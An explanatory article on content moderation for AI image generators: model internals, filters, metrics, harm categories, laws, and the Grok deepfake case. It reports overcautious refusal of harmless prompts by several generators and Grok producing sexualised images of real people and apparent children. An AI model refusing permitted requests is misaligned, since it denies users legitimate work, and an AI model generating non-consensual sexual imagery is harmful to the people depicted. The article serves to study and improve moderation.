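# Content moderation of AI-generated images

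## How image generators work and where they can be checked

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt, and many current models also accept uploaded images. Content moderation of AI-generated images aims to keep these models from producing, or at least delivering, pictures that break the law or the operator's rules. A picture can be harmful because of what it shows, the words in it, or only the combination of the two, as when a harmless photograph and a harmless caption together make an insult. Moderators on a social network see a picture after someone has made and posted it. The operator of an image generator has more places to intervene, because it receives the request first, runs the model, and holds the finished picture before the user sees it. Those places depend on how the models work, which can be illustrated with a harmless request, "a shop sign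 that says OPEN".

### From noise to a shop sign

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described the version behind Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download. This kind of generator has a text encoder, a network that removes noise, and an autoencoder that translates between pixels and a compressed form of the picture called the latent (*What the DAAM*, 2022).

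The text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones, and turns them into lists of numbers. Meanwhile, the program fills a latent with random noise. The network estimates how much of the latent is noise, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and these two steps repeat many times. A decoder then turns the cleaned latent into pixels in a single pass.

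The network learns this from captioned pictures. Developers add a known dose of noise ε to a picture's latent, and training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent at step t, τ(y) is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. Some newer models learn to predict the direction from noise to picture instead, but they still work from noise towards an image in steps. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so one acceptable result is no guarantee about the next.

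The prompt enters the loop through attention layers inside the network. In the cross-attention that Rombach and colleagues use, each layer computes

softmax(QK^T/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers. Q has one row, called a query, for each position in the half-finished picture. For each token of the prompt, K has a row called a key and V has a row called a value. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pairing of a position with a token, and the score is high where the query and key match. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores from growing just because the rows are longer. Softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses those weights to average the values, which carry the information from the prompt. If a patch in the middle of the signboard has a weight of 0.6 on OPEN, 0.3 on "sign"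 and 0.1 on everything else, six tenths of the average it receives comes from the value for OPEN.

Stable Diffusion 3 and some other recent models use joint attention, in which queries, keys and values all come from both the image and the prompt. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, point out that standard cross-attention layers all receive the same fixed encoding of the prompt, whereas joint attention changes that encoding from layer to layer. Methods for editing a model's internals that were designed for cross-attention layers may therefore not work on joint attention.

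### Generators inside a chatbot

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E, which is a diffusion model, the new generator is autoregressive and built into GPT-4o, the model that also writes the chatbot's replies. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it, which is how chatbots produce text. OpenAI trained the model on online images and text jointly, according to its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). Such a design needs no separate text encoder for the shop sign request, because the model can predict each piece of the picture from the conversation, any uploaded photographs and the picture so far.

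A generator can also combine the two approaches. One of OpenAI's sample images hints that GPT-4o does, since it shows a whiteboard diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) and then a diffusion stage to pixels. Outside researchers had to infer the design from GPT-4o's images. For *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), they trained a classifier to distinguish the output of the two kinds of decoder and used it to infer which kind GPT-4o has.

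For moderation, where the generator sits in the system matters more than how it produces images. The chat model reads the request before image generation starts and can decline to call the image tool. But users can now upload a photograph and ask for a changed version, which adds risk. OpenAI also listed the ability to render text and instructional diagrams among those that bring risks earlier models did not have.

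### How generators learned to spell

A generator from 2022 might well have garbled the text on the sign. The release notes for one version of Stable Diffusion listed "cannot render legible text" as a known limitation. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, traced much of the trouble to the text encoder. When a common word is a single token, the encoder receives an identification number for the whole word, not its letters. Common words can therefore be harder to spell than somewhat rarer ones, which the encoder receives in fragments. In their test, T5-XXL, an encoder in wide use at the time, yielded the right spelling for 66 percent of the most common English words and 73 percent of somewhat rarer ones. ByT5, which reads text byte by byte, reached 98 percent on both.

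They then trained image generators that differed only in the encoder and had each one draw four pictures of a sign for each of 500 words. They checked the spelling with optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts text in an image into characters. With encoders that read characters, accuracy was 94 percent on common words and 83 percent on rare ones, compared with 75 and 47 percent without them. The other models sometimes drew "fighted" when asked for "fought", which suggests that they were working from the word's meaning and a rule of grammar. On general prompts, however, human raters thought the ordinary encoder's pictures matched the request better 60 percent of the time than those made with an encoder that read only characters. Combining the two encoders closed the gap.

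Later developers also found other ways to produce legible text. According to *Generative Models* (2026), early Stable Diffusion models relied only on CLIP, an encoder that handles visual concepts and style well but detailed text poorly. Version 3 added T5-XXL, a large text encoder. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that raters preferred the version without T5-XXL to the full model in 50 percent of comparisons on visual appeal, but in only 38 percent on written text. It seems that a large enough encoder can improve lettering even if it doesn't process individual letters. This fits an earlier finding in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) that enlarging the text encoder improved results more than enlarging the image network.

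Training data also helped models render text. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a downloadable model whose text encoder is a vision-language model, which takes images and text together. The Qwen team made training images of text: paragraphs on plain backgrounds, words composited onto paper or wooden boards in realistic scenes, and slides and interface mock-ups with their wording swapped. Training began with pictures without text, then moved to single lines and later to paragraphs. The team also retrained the decoder on documents and posters, because small letters can blur when the decoder converts the latent to pixels. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) follows a similar curriculum, from single words to multi-line paragraphs.

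Text rendering has improved sharply since then. *UltraText Bench* (2026) tests models on scenes with several blocks of exact text, such as a bakery front with a shop name, a tagline, a menu and opening hours. On its 100-point scale, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scores 7.48, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 37.91, the best downloadable model 77.89, and GPT Image 2 99.35. The scores are a judge model's ratings, not percentages of correct letters, and the judge sometimes gave full marks to pictures with damaged small print. In *TextCanvasBench*, Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models two prompts on the same travel theme. All five drew coherent illustrations from the short prompt, but when the other prompt spelled out a full guide with several sections and paragraphs, the downloadable models dropped or corrupted more of the text than the closed ones. A model that scores low on dense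 text may still be able to render a single legible word, which is enough for a slur.

Generators that can write long text create a different danger, because their pictures can carry usable instructions, whereas earlier generators produced gibberish. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried to get infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances, and that a bioweapons expert judged a limited number accurate enough to do so. The same model has a mode that searches the web and expands a basic prompt into a researched picture, so the image can contain words that the user never typed and that a check on the request alone would miss.

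### Four places to step in

The journey of the shop sign passes four points at which somebody can exercise control.

The earliest place to check is the training data. The Qwen team removed sexual, violent and otherwise offensive images at the first stage of its filtering, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes classifiers that remove or reduce explicit material in the training data. Filtering probably prevents offensive imagery better than offensive text, because a model that has learned letters well enough to write OPEN can put them in another order, even if the resulting word never appeared in a training picture.

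Next, a prompt filter checks the request's text and any uploaded image before generation. In OpenAI's current system, a language model first compares the request with the company's policy. A second model, which reasons about images and text together, then examines everything that goes into the image tool. The prompt "A shop sign that says OPEN" contains nothing that either model should block.

Developers can change a generator's weights, which are set during training, or the signals that pass through its layers as it produces an image. Staniszewski and colleagues changed the signals by replacing keys and values in certain attention layers. A small group of these layers largely determines what text appears in the image.

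The last point for checking is the finished image, which an output filter examines before the user sees it. Only this check examines the picture itself, so only it can catch harm that the request did not reveal. But it runs after the operator has paid for the computation to generate the image.

Who controls these four points depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change.

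| Point of control | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider | The original developer, then anyone who trains the model further |
| Request | The provider | Whoever runs the copy |
| Model internals | The provider | The original developer until release, then anyone with a copy |
| Finished image | The provider | Whoever runs the copy |

The entries in the right-hand column follow from the fact that people can download the model and run it themselves. A company that offers an open-weight model through its own website can filter requests and pictures as strictly as OpenAI does, while a person who runs the same model at home may filter nothing. After release, the original developer influences the model's output through what the weights already contain, and further training can change that too. Open weights also let outsiders do safety work that only the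 provider could do on a closed model. Staniszewski and colleagues needed the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 to learn how to suppress toxic text in its pictures, and they used the same access to make a downloadable model better at writing text in general.

### Counting what a check catches

Every filter misses some violations and flags some harmless images. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 images, of which 100 violate the policy, and an output filter flags 150 images. If 90 of those are violations and 60 are harmless, the filter has missed 10 violations and wrongly flagged 60 images.

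Suppose a filter checks 10,000 images, 100 of which violate the policy, and flags 150, including 90 of the violating ones. Recall is the share of violating images that the filter catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The other ten get through. Precision is the share of flagged images that violate the policy, here 90 out of 150, or 60 percent. The other 60 flagged images are false positives, which look to users like refusals for no reason. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the filter flags, here 60 out of 9,900, or about 0.6 percent.

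Although the filter flags only 0.6 percent of harmless images, its precision is just 60 percent because harmless images far outnumber violations. If only 10 of the 10,000 images were violations, the same filter would catch nine and still flag about 60 harmless ones, and precision would fall to roughly 13 percent. Precision measured on a test set full of violations is therefore a poor estimate of precision on ordinary traffic, where violations are presumably much rarer.

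An operator can usually adjust a filter's threshold so that it misses fewer images but wrongly flags more, or the reverse. OpenAI did this in 2025 with a classifier that looks for photorealistic children in uploaded pictures, tuning it to count doubtful cases as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, 1,113 of them of children, the classifier had 97 percent recall for children and 80 percent precision. It therefore missed about 33 pictures of children and wrongly flagged about 270 others, some of them presumably of young-looking adults. Whether that balance is acceptable depends on the harm in question, and few people would accept it for a filter on mild swearing.

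All of these figures also require the images to be sorted into violating and harmless first. In its 2026 tests, OpenAI used an automated grader for this and took the consensus of ten judgements per image. If the grader overlooks a kind of harm, images with that harm are not counted as violations, and recall looks better than it is.

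## Deciding what to block

Somebody has to define violations before a filter or an automated grader can find them. "No offensive images" is too vague, because two reviewers who accept the rule may still disagree about a photograph of a battlefield. A rule that people and classifiers can apply describes observable features, lists exceptions and specifies the response to a violation. It also specifies which evidence counts besides the finished image, since the prompt, an uploaded photograph and the type of account can all affect the decision.

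### Turning values into measurements

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt at such rules from Google Research, defines three harms for an example system. Sexually explicit content shows graphic sexual acts, realistic sex toys or sexual body parts. Graphic violence and gore covers extreme and realistic violence, blood, body parts or viscera. Hateful content "expresses, incites, or promotes hate, violence, or serious harm" based on race, gender, religion, disability or another listed trait. A reviewer can see blood but has to infer whether a picture promotes hate, so the definition of hateful content needs many more worked examples than the definition of gore.

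A harmful image counts against the system whether the user asked for it or a neutral prompt produced it. The main measure is the safe rate:

safe rate = 1 − (harmful images ÷ all images generated)

The operator sets a minimum safe rate for all images and a separate one for each type of harm, because some harms are worse than others. If 50 of 10,000 images are harmful, the overall safe rate is 99.5 percent. That might be tolerable if all 50 show too much blood, but it would be a disaster if they show child abuse.

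Hao and colleagues also wanted operators to measure unfairness, because a moderation system can learn prejudices from its training data. One of their tests compares prompts that mention a group with prompts that don't. If a system fails on 1 percent of requests for "a CEO" and 8 percent of requests for "a female CEO", the seven-point gap suggests that moderation is removing women from the results. The paper's formula subtracts the second rate from the first and requires the result to stay below a limit. Here the result is minus seven, which would pass, so an operator should use the absolute difference.

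They also propose a test for stereotypes, such as prompts containing "lesbian" that mostly return sexual pictures. It measures how strongly a word w goes together with an image concept c:

nPMI(w, c) = log[P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] / (−log P(w, c))

P(w) and P(c) are how often the word and the concept occur, and P(w, c) is how often they occur together. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of a prompt and its image, 20 prompts contain the word, 50 images are sexual, and 10 pairs meet both conditions. Chance alone would give about one such pair. The formula gives 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

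"Metric equity" concerns whether the finished product works equally well for different groups, for example by completing requests for non-Western clothing as often as requests for Western clothing.

Hao and colleagues used the three harms only as illustrations and wrote that a real system should cover many more. They mentioned sexual images made without consent as a form of misuse but did not define them separately. By 2026, lawmakers in several places had made that harm a priority.

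### Where the harm lies

A fuller policy needs about nine categories. A reviewer can apply some of them by looking at the image alone, but others require information the image doesn't contain.

| Category | Where the harm mainly lies | What the image alone may not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | The picture | Whether the user is an adult who wants it |
| CSAM | The picture, and the child if a real one is shown | Whether a real child is in danger |
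| Sexual images of real people | The person shown | Whether that person exists and consented |
| Violence | The picture | Whether it serves news, medicine or history |
| Hate | The picture, the rendered text or the two together | Whether the maker endorses or documents it |
| Extremism | Symbols, slogans and the intended use | Whether it is for recruitment or teaching |
| Self-harm | The picture, or text that encourages or instructs | Whether the user is at risk |
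| Political deception | The person shown and the intended use | Whether viewers will take it for real |
| Dangerous instructions | The rendered text and diagrams | Whether the instructions work |

The policy on ordinary sexual content and violence depends heavily on the product. An adult art service can reasonably allow images that a homework app would block. In either case, reviewers need a rule that lists visible features, such as exposed genitals or open wounds, and doesn't leave them to judge what is "tasteful".

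There is no such choice with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026), from a non-profit that supplies detection tools, defines the term to include images of wholly synthetic children, altered photographs of real children and new images made from old abuse material. A synthetic image can do harm even when no child was involved in making it, because investigators have to work out whether each new image shows a child who needs help, and large numbers of generated images slow that search. The usual first check, matching images against databases of known material, also misses new ones.

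Whether a sexual image of a real person is acceptable depends on that person's consent, which no classifier can detect. Operators therefore need a rule based on something they can observe. For a general image editor, a workable rule is to refuse any request to undress or sexualise a person in an uploaded photograph, even if the user claims to have permission. The operator doesn't need to know who the person is to apply this rule.

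Whether an image is hateful or extremist often depends on its text or context. A picture of an animal is harmless until a caption compares an ethnic group to it, and a flag may appear in a recruitment poster or a history lesson. Similarly, a picture of a political candidate in handcuffs might be satire on a magazine cover but fraud when someone presents it as a news photograph. An official-looking notice with the wrong polling date misleads voters entirely through its text. For self-harm, a policy has to separate pictures of recovery or grief from pictures that make injury attractive and from text that explains a method.

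Image generators can now draw usable instructions, so a policy that considers only a picture's subject will miss some harmful images. For example, a picture of a laboratory bench has an innocent subject, but its labels and quantities can make it harmful.

### The cost of blocking too little and too much

The argument for strict blocking is strongest when an image can cause harm as soon as it exists. A person shown in a fake nude can suffer harassment or extortion before any moderator acts, and copies can remain after the original is deleted. These images are also easy to make. In Thorn's research, 70 percent of the young people who admitted making deepfake nudes of others had downloaded the app they used through their device's app store. Refusing to generate such images protects the target and does little to hinder anyone with a legitimate purpose.

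Broad blocking also does harm. A filter that treats every nude as pornography removes figure drawing and breast-screening leaflets, and one that treats every mention of a persecuted group as hate removes pictures of that group. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) compared the written safety rules of five platforms with the behaviour of five models, using prompts about depicting people in ways that might attract stigma. The models departed from the published rules, at times by censoring too much. When this happens, people cannot use the rules to predict what a system will refuse, and they have little basis for an appeal.

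A filter that is too strict for a group can also miss images that harm it. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts on guidelines for images of people who are blind or have low vision, and of people with dwarfism. Each guideline lists six harms, including mechanical-looking eyes and misused canes for blindness, and adults drawn as children or as fantasy characters for dwarfism. Members of each community wrote 400 prompts about everyday life, and the team ran each prompt through three image generators. General-purpose detectors such as LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 rated all 2,400 images safe, but the experts found at least one harm in 32.2 percent of the images for blindness and 37.5 percent of those for dwarfism. The figure for blindness is less certain because the experts agreed less often there and a single expert labelled most images.

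Models that received the new guidelines without examples did worse than random guessing. After the team added examples or broke the task into questions, GPT-4o reached F1 scores of 0.50 for one community and 0.78 for the other. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Detectors of general harms reach about 0.9.

These results support separate rules for separate communities, but they don't support blocking every image that breaks one. If an operator blocked them all, someone who asked for a picture of a blind person cooking dinner might get nothing about a third of the time. It is better to replace a demeaning picture with a new one that depicts the person correctly.

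Lawmakers can also ban too much. In July 2026, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification, the use of AI to undress people in photographs. Masnick, a writer for the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for xAI or nudification apps, but he called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional.

How strictly an operator enforces a rule and how much the rule covers are separate choices, though people often treat them as one. An operator can refuse every request to undress a person in a photograph and still allow nudes of invented adults, medical drawings and pictures of gay couples. Vague categories cause most of the harm from over-blocking. When violations are rare, false blocks can outnumber correct ones.

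### Choosing a response

Refusal suits requests with no acceptable version, such as sexual images of a classmate, but it works poorly for most others. If a user wants a picture of a politician taking a bribe for a satirical article, the system can transform the request by drawing an invented politician instead. Hao and colleagues suggest a kind of transformation for fairness, in which the system generates new images if the people in the first ones are too alike. If someone asks for images of self-harm, the system should refuse and point them to a crisis line.

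A warning or label suits a legitimate image that could upset or mislead viewers, such as a realistic reconstruction of a massacre. It does little to help the target of a fake nude, because viewers still see the image even if they know it is fake.

Platforms suspend or report users for what they have done, so these steps require better evidence than refusing a request. A user who is wrongly refused loses a picture, but a wrong suspension can take away an account they need for work, and a wrong report can bring the police. A single automated flag is poor grounds for suspending anyone, except perhaps for the gravest harms. Repeated attempts after clear refusals are much better evidence.

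Reporting is mainly used for CSAM. American providers must report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. Masnick describes people being arrested for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after the social network X reported them.

### A slur on a museum poster

Suppose a curator preparing an exhibition on discrimination asks for a 1920s-style poster that advertises a segregated dance hall and contains a racial slur. The category is hate, the harm is in the poster's text, and no real person appears. Under Hao and colleagues' definition, the poster expresses hate even though the exhibition condemns it, so a rule that blocked all hateful images would reject the request.

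An exception for education seems reasonable, but it should depend on something harder to fake than a prompt that says "for a museum", such as an account that the operator has verified as belonging to an institution. Even an image made for a museum can be shared elsewhere within seconds.

On an ordinary account, the best response is probably to transform the request. The system draws the poster with a blank strip in place of the slur and labels it as a modern reconstruction. The curator's designer can then add the word in a few minutes. The label is useful in any case, because a convincingly aged poster could later pass for a genuine artefact. If an original survives, a scan of it would be better evidence than any generated image.

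On the verified account, the system can draw the full word, keep the label and record the reason. It must also tell the output filter that the word was allowed, or the filter will detect a slur in the image's text and block the image.

Small changes to the request would reverse the decision. If the curator dropped the historical setting, added a living person's name or asked for versions of the poster aimed at twenty other groups, the system should refuse. A policy should list these variants next to the original case, because reviewers learn more from two nearly identical requests with different answers than from a longer definition.

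### What the law requires

Since 2 December 2026, Europe has had the most detailed legal duties on generators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, added two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that generate CSAM, and the other covers systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent.

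A provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards cover all four points of control: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts, and classifying outputs. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how they release the model, for instance as open weights. A user breaks the law only by using the system for the purpose of making the banned material.

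The ban on intimate images is a good example of an observable rule. It lists the body parts that count: genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It excludes cartoonish bodies, unidentifiable people, and partial nudity that reveals none of those parts. Medical simulations and clothing try-on tools remain lawful if they expose no intimate parts or the person consents. The ban also excludes edits that don't make an existing intimate picture more explicit, such as adding a text heading. It therefore doesn't cover adding a humiliating caption to a real nude photograph, although other laws may apply, and an operator that cares about the person targeted would want to refuse the request anyway.

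This narrowness was deliberate. In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* argued that a ban should generally spare images of people who don't exist and apply only to systems without adequate safeguards. The final text largely matches both recommendations.

Fines for breaking the EU's bans can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The Commission has also asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop nudification apps from spreading. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still online on the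 first day.

When a developer tests whether its model can produce CSAM, a successful test creates illegal material. The EU regulation allows such testing only where national law provides a defence for it. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting designated developers and child-protection bodies run these tests. In December 2025, it announced a plan to outlaw nudification tools.

Article 50 of the AI Act separately requires providers to mark generated images in a form that software can detect (summarised in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The grace period for this requirement ended on 2 December 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' commentary *EU AI Act's New CSAM Prohibition and SME Relief*. Marking images helps against political deception, but it does not make a forbidden image lawful.

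The American Take It Down Act applies later, once an image has been shared. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and since May 2026 it has required covered platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a notice from the Federal Trade Commission, adds that platforms must also remove copies, and that people can report platforms that don't comply. The removal duty falls on services that host what users share, so a company that only generates images can comply without filtering prompts.

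Britain's Online Safety Act also centres on services where people share content. It treats a post containing a generated image like any other post, as the law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only to its own user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies the greater of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

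### The Grok case

Grok is built into X, and around New Year 2026 users could get it to alter photographs of real people with a short request. Because Grok posted many of the results directly on X, one request could both create and spread an abusive image.

Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced vary with the definition. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent contained people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The broadcaster DW reports three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, tens of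 thousands of which appear to depict children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, classifies at least 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but no regulator has yet ruled on how many meet the legal definition.

X first limited the tool to paying subscribers but did not change what the tool would make. By mid-January it had promised to stop Grok from "undressing" real people where that is illegal, as IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported. An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the European Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit deepfakes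 were still on the platform.

Vergnolle traces the failure to choices made well before January. X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires, but none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". According to internal documents, Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025. A simple rule against undressing people in uploaded photographs would have covered many of the requests. The EU's new ban on intimate images might not, because much of the trend involved putting people in bikinis, and the ban excludes images that show no intimate parts. An operator that blocks only what the ban covers could still generate many of the same images.

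The official cases are unfinished. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026, and its only published finding so far is that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026, updated 14 October). Ofcom says this was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X has since fixed it. Ofcom has now narrowed the case to illegal content and has not issued even a provisional notice that X broke the law. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites Reuters, not Ofcom, for the finding that Grok still sexualised people whom users described as not consenting.

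The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On 3 December, Vergnolle referred to its outcome as still to come.

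## Checking the request before an image is made

To enforce a rule such as a ban on undressing people in uploaded photographs, operators need software that applies it to each request. They mainly use three kinds of prompt filter: lists of forbidden words, classifiers that work on a numerical encoding of the prompt, and language models that read the prompt together with a written policy.

### Word lists

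A word list is a set of banned terms that a program searches for in the prompt. The search takes almost no time, and the operator can tell a user exactly which word caused the block.

A program that searches prompts for banned words can't account for their meaning. If it searches for a string of letters anywhere in the prompt, a ban on "kill" blocks "a skilled carpenter". If it searches only for whole words, a ban on "shoot" still blocks "a bamboo shoot". It also misses requests it should block, so a children's app that bans "beer" will still draw "a pint of stout".

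In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) tested a word list on sets of prompts, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50 percent. The list classified 80.5 percent of all prompts correctly when the harmful ones contained its terms, and 54.9 percent when synonyms replaced those terms.

### Classifiers on the prompt's embedding

An embedding is the list of numbers that a text encoder produces from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a filter can compare meanings instead of letters. Latent Guard does this with the encoder that the image generator already uses. For each banned concept, a small trained layer uses cross-attention to give most weight to the words in the prompt that bear on that concept, and condenses the prompt into a vector h_p. The filter blocks the prompt if, for any concept with vector h_c,

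1 − cos(h_c, h_p) < γ

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so the left side is small when the prompt is close to the concept. The operator sets the threshold γ.

To train the layer, the researchers had a language model write prompts in pairs, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". The layer learns to place the first near "murder" and the second far from it, so it has to focus on the harmful part of the sentence and not on the man. Without the harmless prompts, the filter's score on synonyms fell from 0.91 to 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

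Latent Guard classified 83 percent of prompts correctly in the synonym test and took about a millisecond to check each prompt against 578 concepts. A language model with seven billion parameters took 383 milliseconds and scored 76 percent, though current language models would probably do better. An operator can add a concept, such as a newly elected president's name, without retraining the filter. But the filter covers only the concepts on its list, so a school that lists "alcohol" and forgets "smoking" may still get pictures of cigarettes. When Liu and colleagues removed half the concepts, accuracy on one outside test set dropped from 79 to 60 percent.

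*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer design from Alibaba, does not use the list. It averages the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens and passes the result to a small network, which grades the prompt for pornography and gore and checks for five protected cartoon characters. In tests on five open-weight generators, it wrongly flagged 3.8 to 6.6 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0 and 13.1 percent for two classifiers that used their own, smaller encoders. Recent generators use large language models as text encoders, so a filter that reuses the generator's encoding gets a better representation of the prompt without having to encode it again. However, the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, and ordinary requests may be harder to classify.

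These classifiers can also react to the dialect of a prompt. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, gave NSFW-T, a small open-source text classifier, a request for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. The request scored 0.07, below the blocking threshold of 0.5. The same scene described in African American Vernacular English scored 0.69.

### Language models that read the policy

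A trained classifier infers the rule it enforces from thousands of examples labelled by people, so changing the policy means retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight language model that takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy, for example by adding a sentence that exempts verified museums.

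This flexibility requires a lot of computation. OpenAI uses an internal model of the same kind for image generation and other products, and in some launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16 percent of all computation. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than such a model.

Putting a fast classifier first and sending only doubtful prompts to the language model can reduce processing time. At 383 milliseconds each, 10,000 prompts take the model about 64 minutes. If a one-millisecond classifier forwards only 5 percent of them, the total falls to less than three and a half minutes. The classifier needs very high recall, because the language model does not check any harmful prompts that the classifier approves.

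Systems that use language models still block harmless requests. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested image generators on 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky. One is a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated an image. On harmless prompts about private individuals, DALL·E 3 refused 7.5 percent through its programming interface and 88 percent through ChatGPT. The image model was the same in both cases, so the chat layer presumably caused most of the difference.

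Those rates overstate what ordinary users encountered, because the researchers kept prompts that another model tended to refuse. Models that handled harmful prompts more safely also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so some of their apparent safety came from refusing more prompts of all kinds.

A language model can also understand a prompt correctly and still miss the harm. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "naked running is forbidden". The sentence states an acceptable rule, but an image generator has trouble depicting a prohibition and may draw a naked runner.

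### When the request includes a photograph

Once users can upload pictures, the text of a harmful request may show no sign of harm. For example, "Make it shorter" is acceptable if the photograph shows a fence, but not if the edit would shorten a colleague's skirt.

An image-editing tool needs to check the photograph and the instruction together to block an unacceptable combination without also blocking acceptable ones. Suppose the tool receives photographs of a shop mannequin and a real colleague, each with the instructions "put her in a raincoat" and "put her in a swimsuit". The operator wants to block only the colleague in the swimsuit. A separate text filter would have to reject every swimsuit request, which would stop the shop from advertising its stock. A separate image filter would have to reject the colleague's photograph, which would also block the raincoat edit.

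OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists a check that analyzes uploaded images and prompts together to look for malicious edits. It also lists classifiers that examine uploaded images for content that breaks the rules. These are useful alongside the combined check because an abusive photograph should be blocked whatever edit the user requests. The combined check matters more as editing improves. The 2.5 model keeps more of the original picture's detail when editing, and OpenAI warns that its greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing. The card gives results only for the safety system as a whole, so it doesn't show how many harmful edits the combined check stops.

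### Rewriting instead of refusing

A filter that finds a problem can also change the request and let the generation go ahead. This suits users who want something acceptable but phrased it badly, or whose request has one unacceptable detail. If the only problem is the wording on a sign, a developer can instead replace just that wording inside the model.

OpenAI built prompt rewriting into DALL·E 3. According to *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (Pladet, 2024), a master's thesis at TU Delft, the system translated prompts in other languages into English and then added detail to every prompt. Pladet scored prompts before and after rewriting with Perspective API, a tool that rates how offensive text is. The rewritten versions were often milder, except for violent prompts in Dutch. Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting prompts reduced needless refusals but often changed the prompts' meaning.

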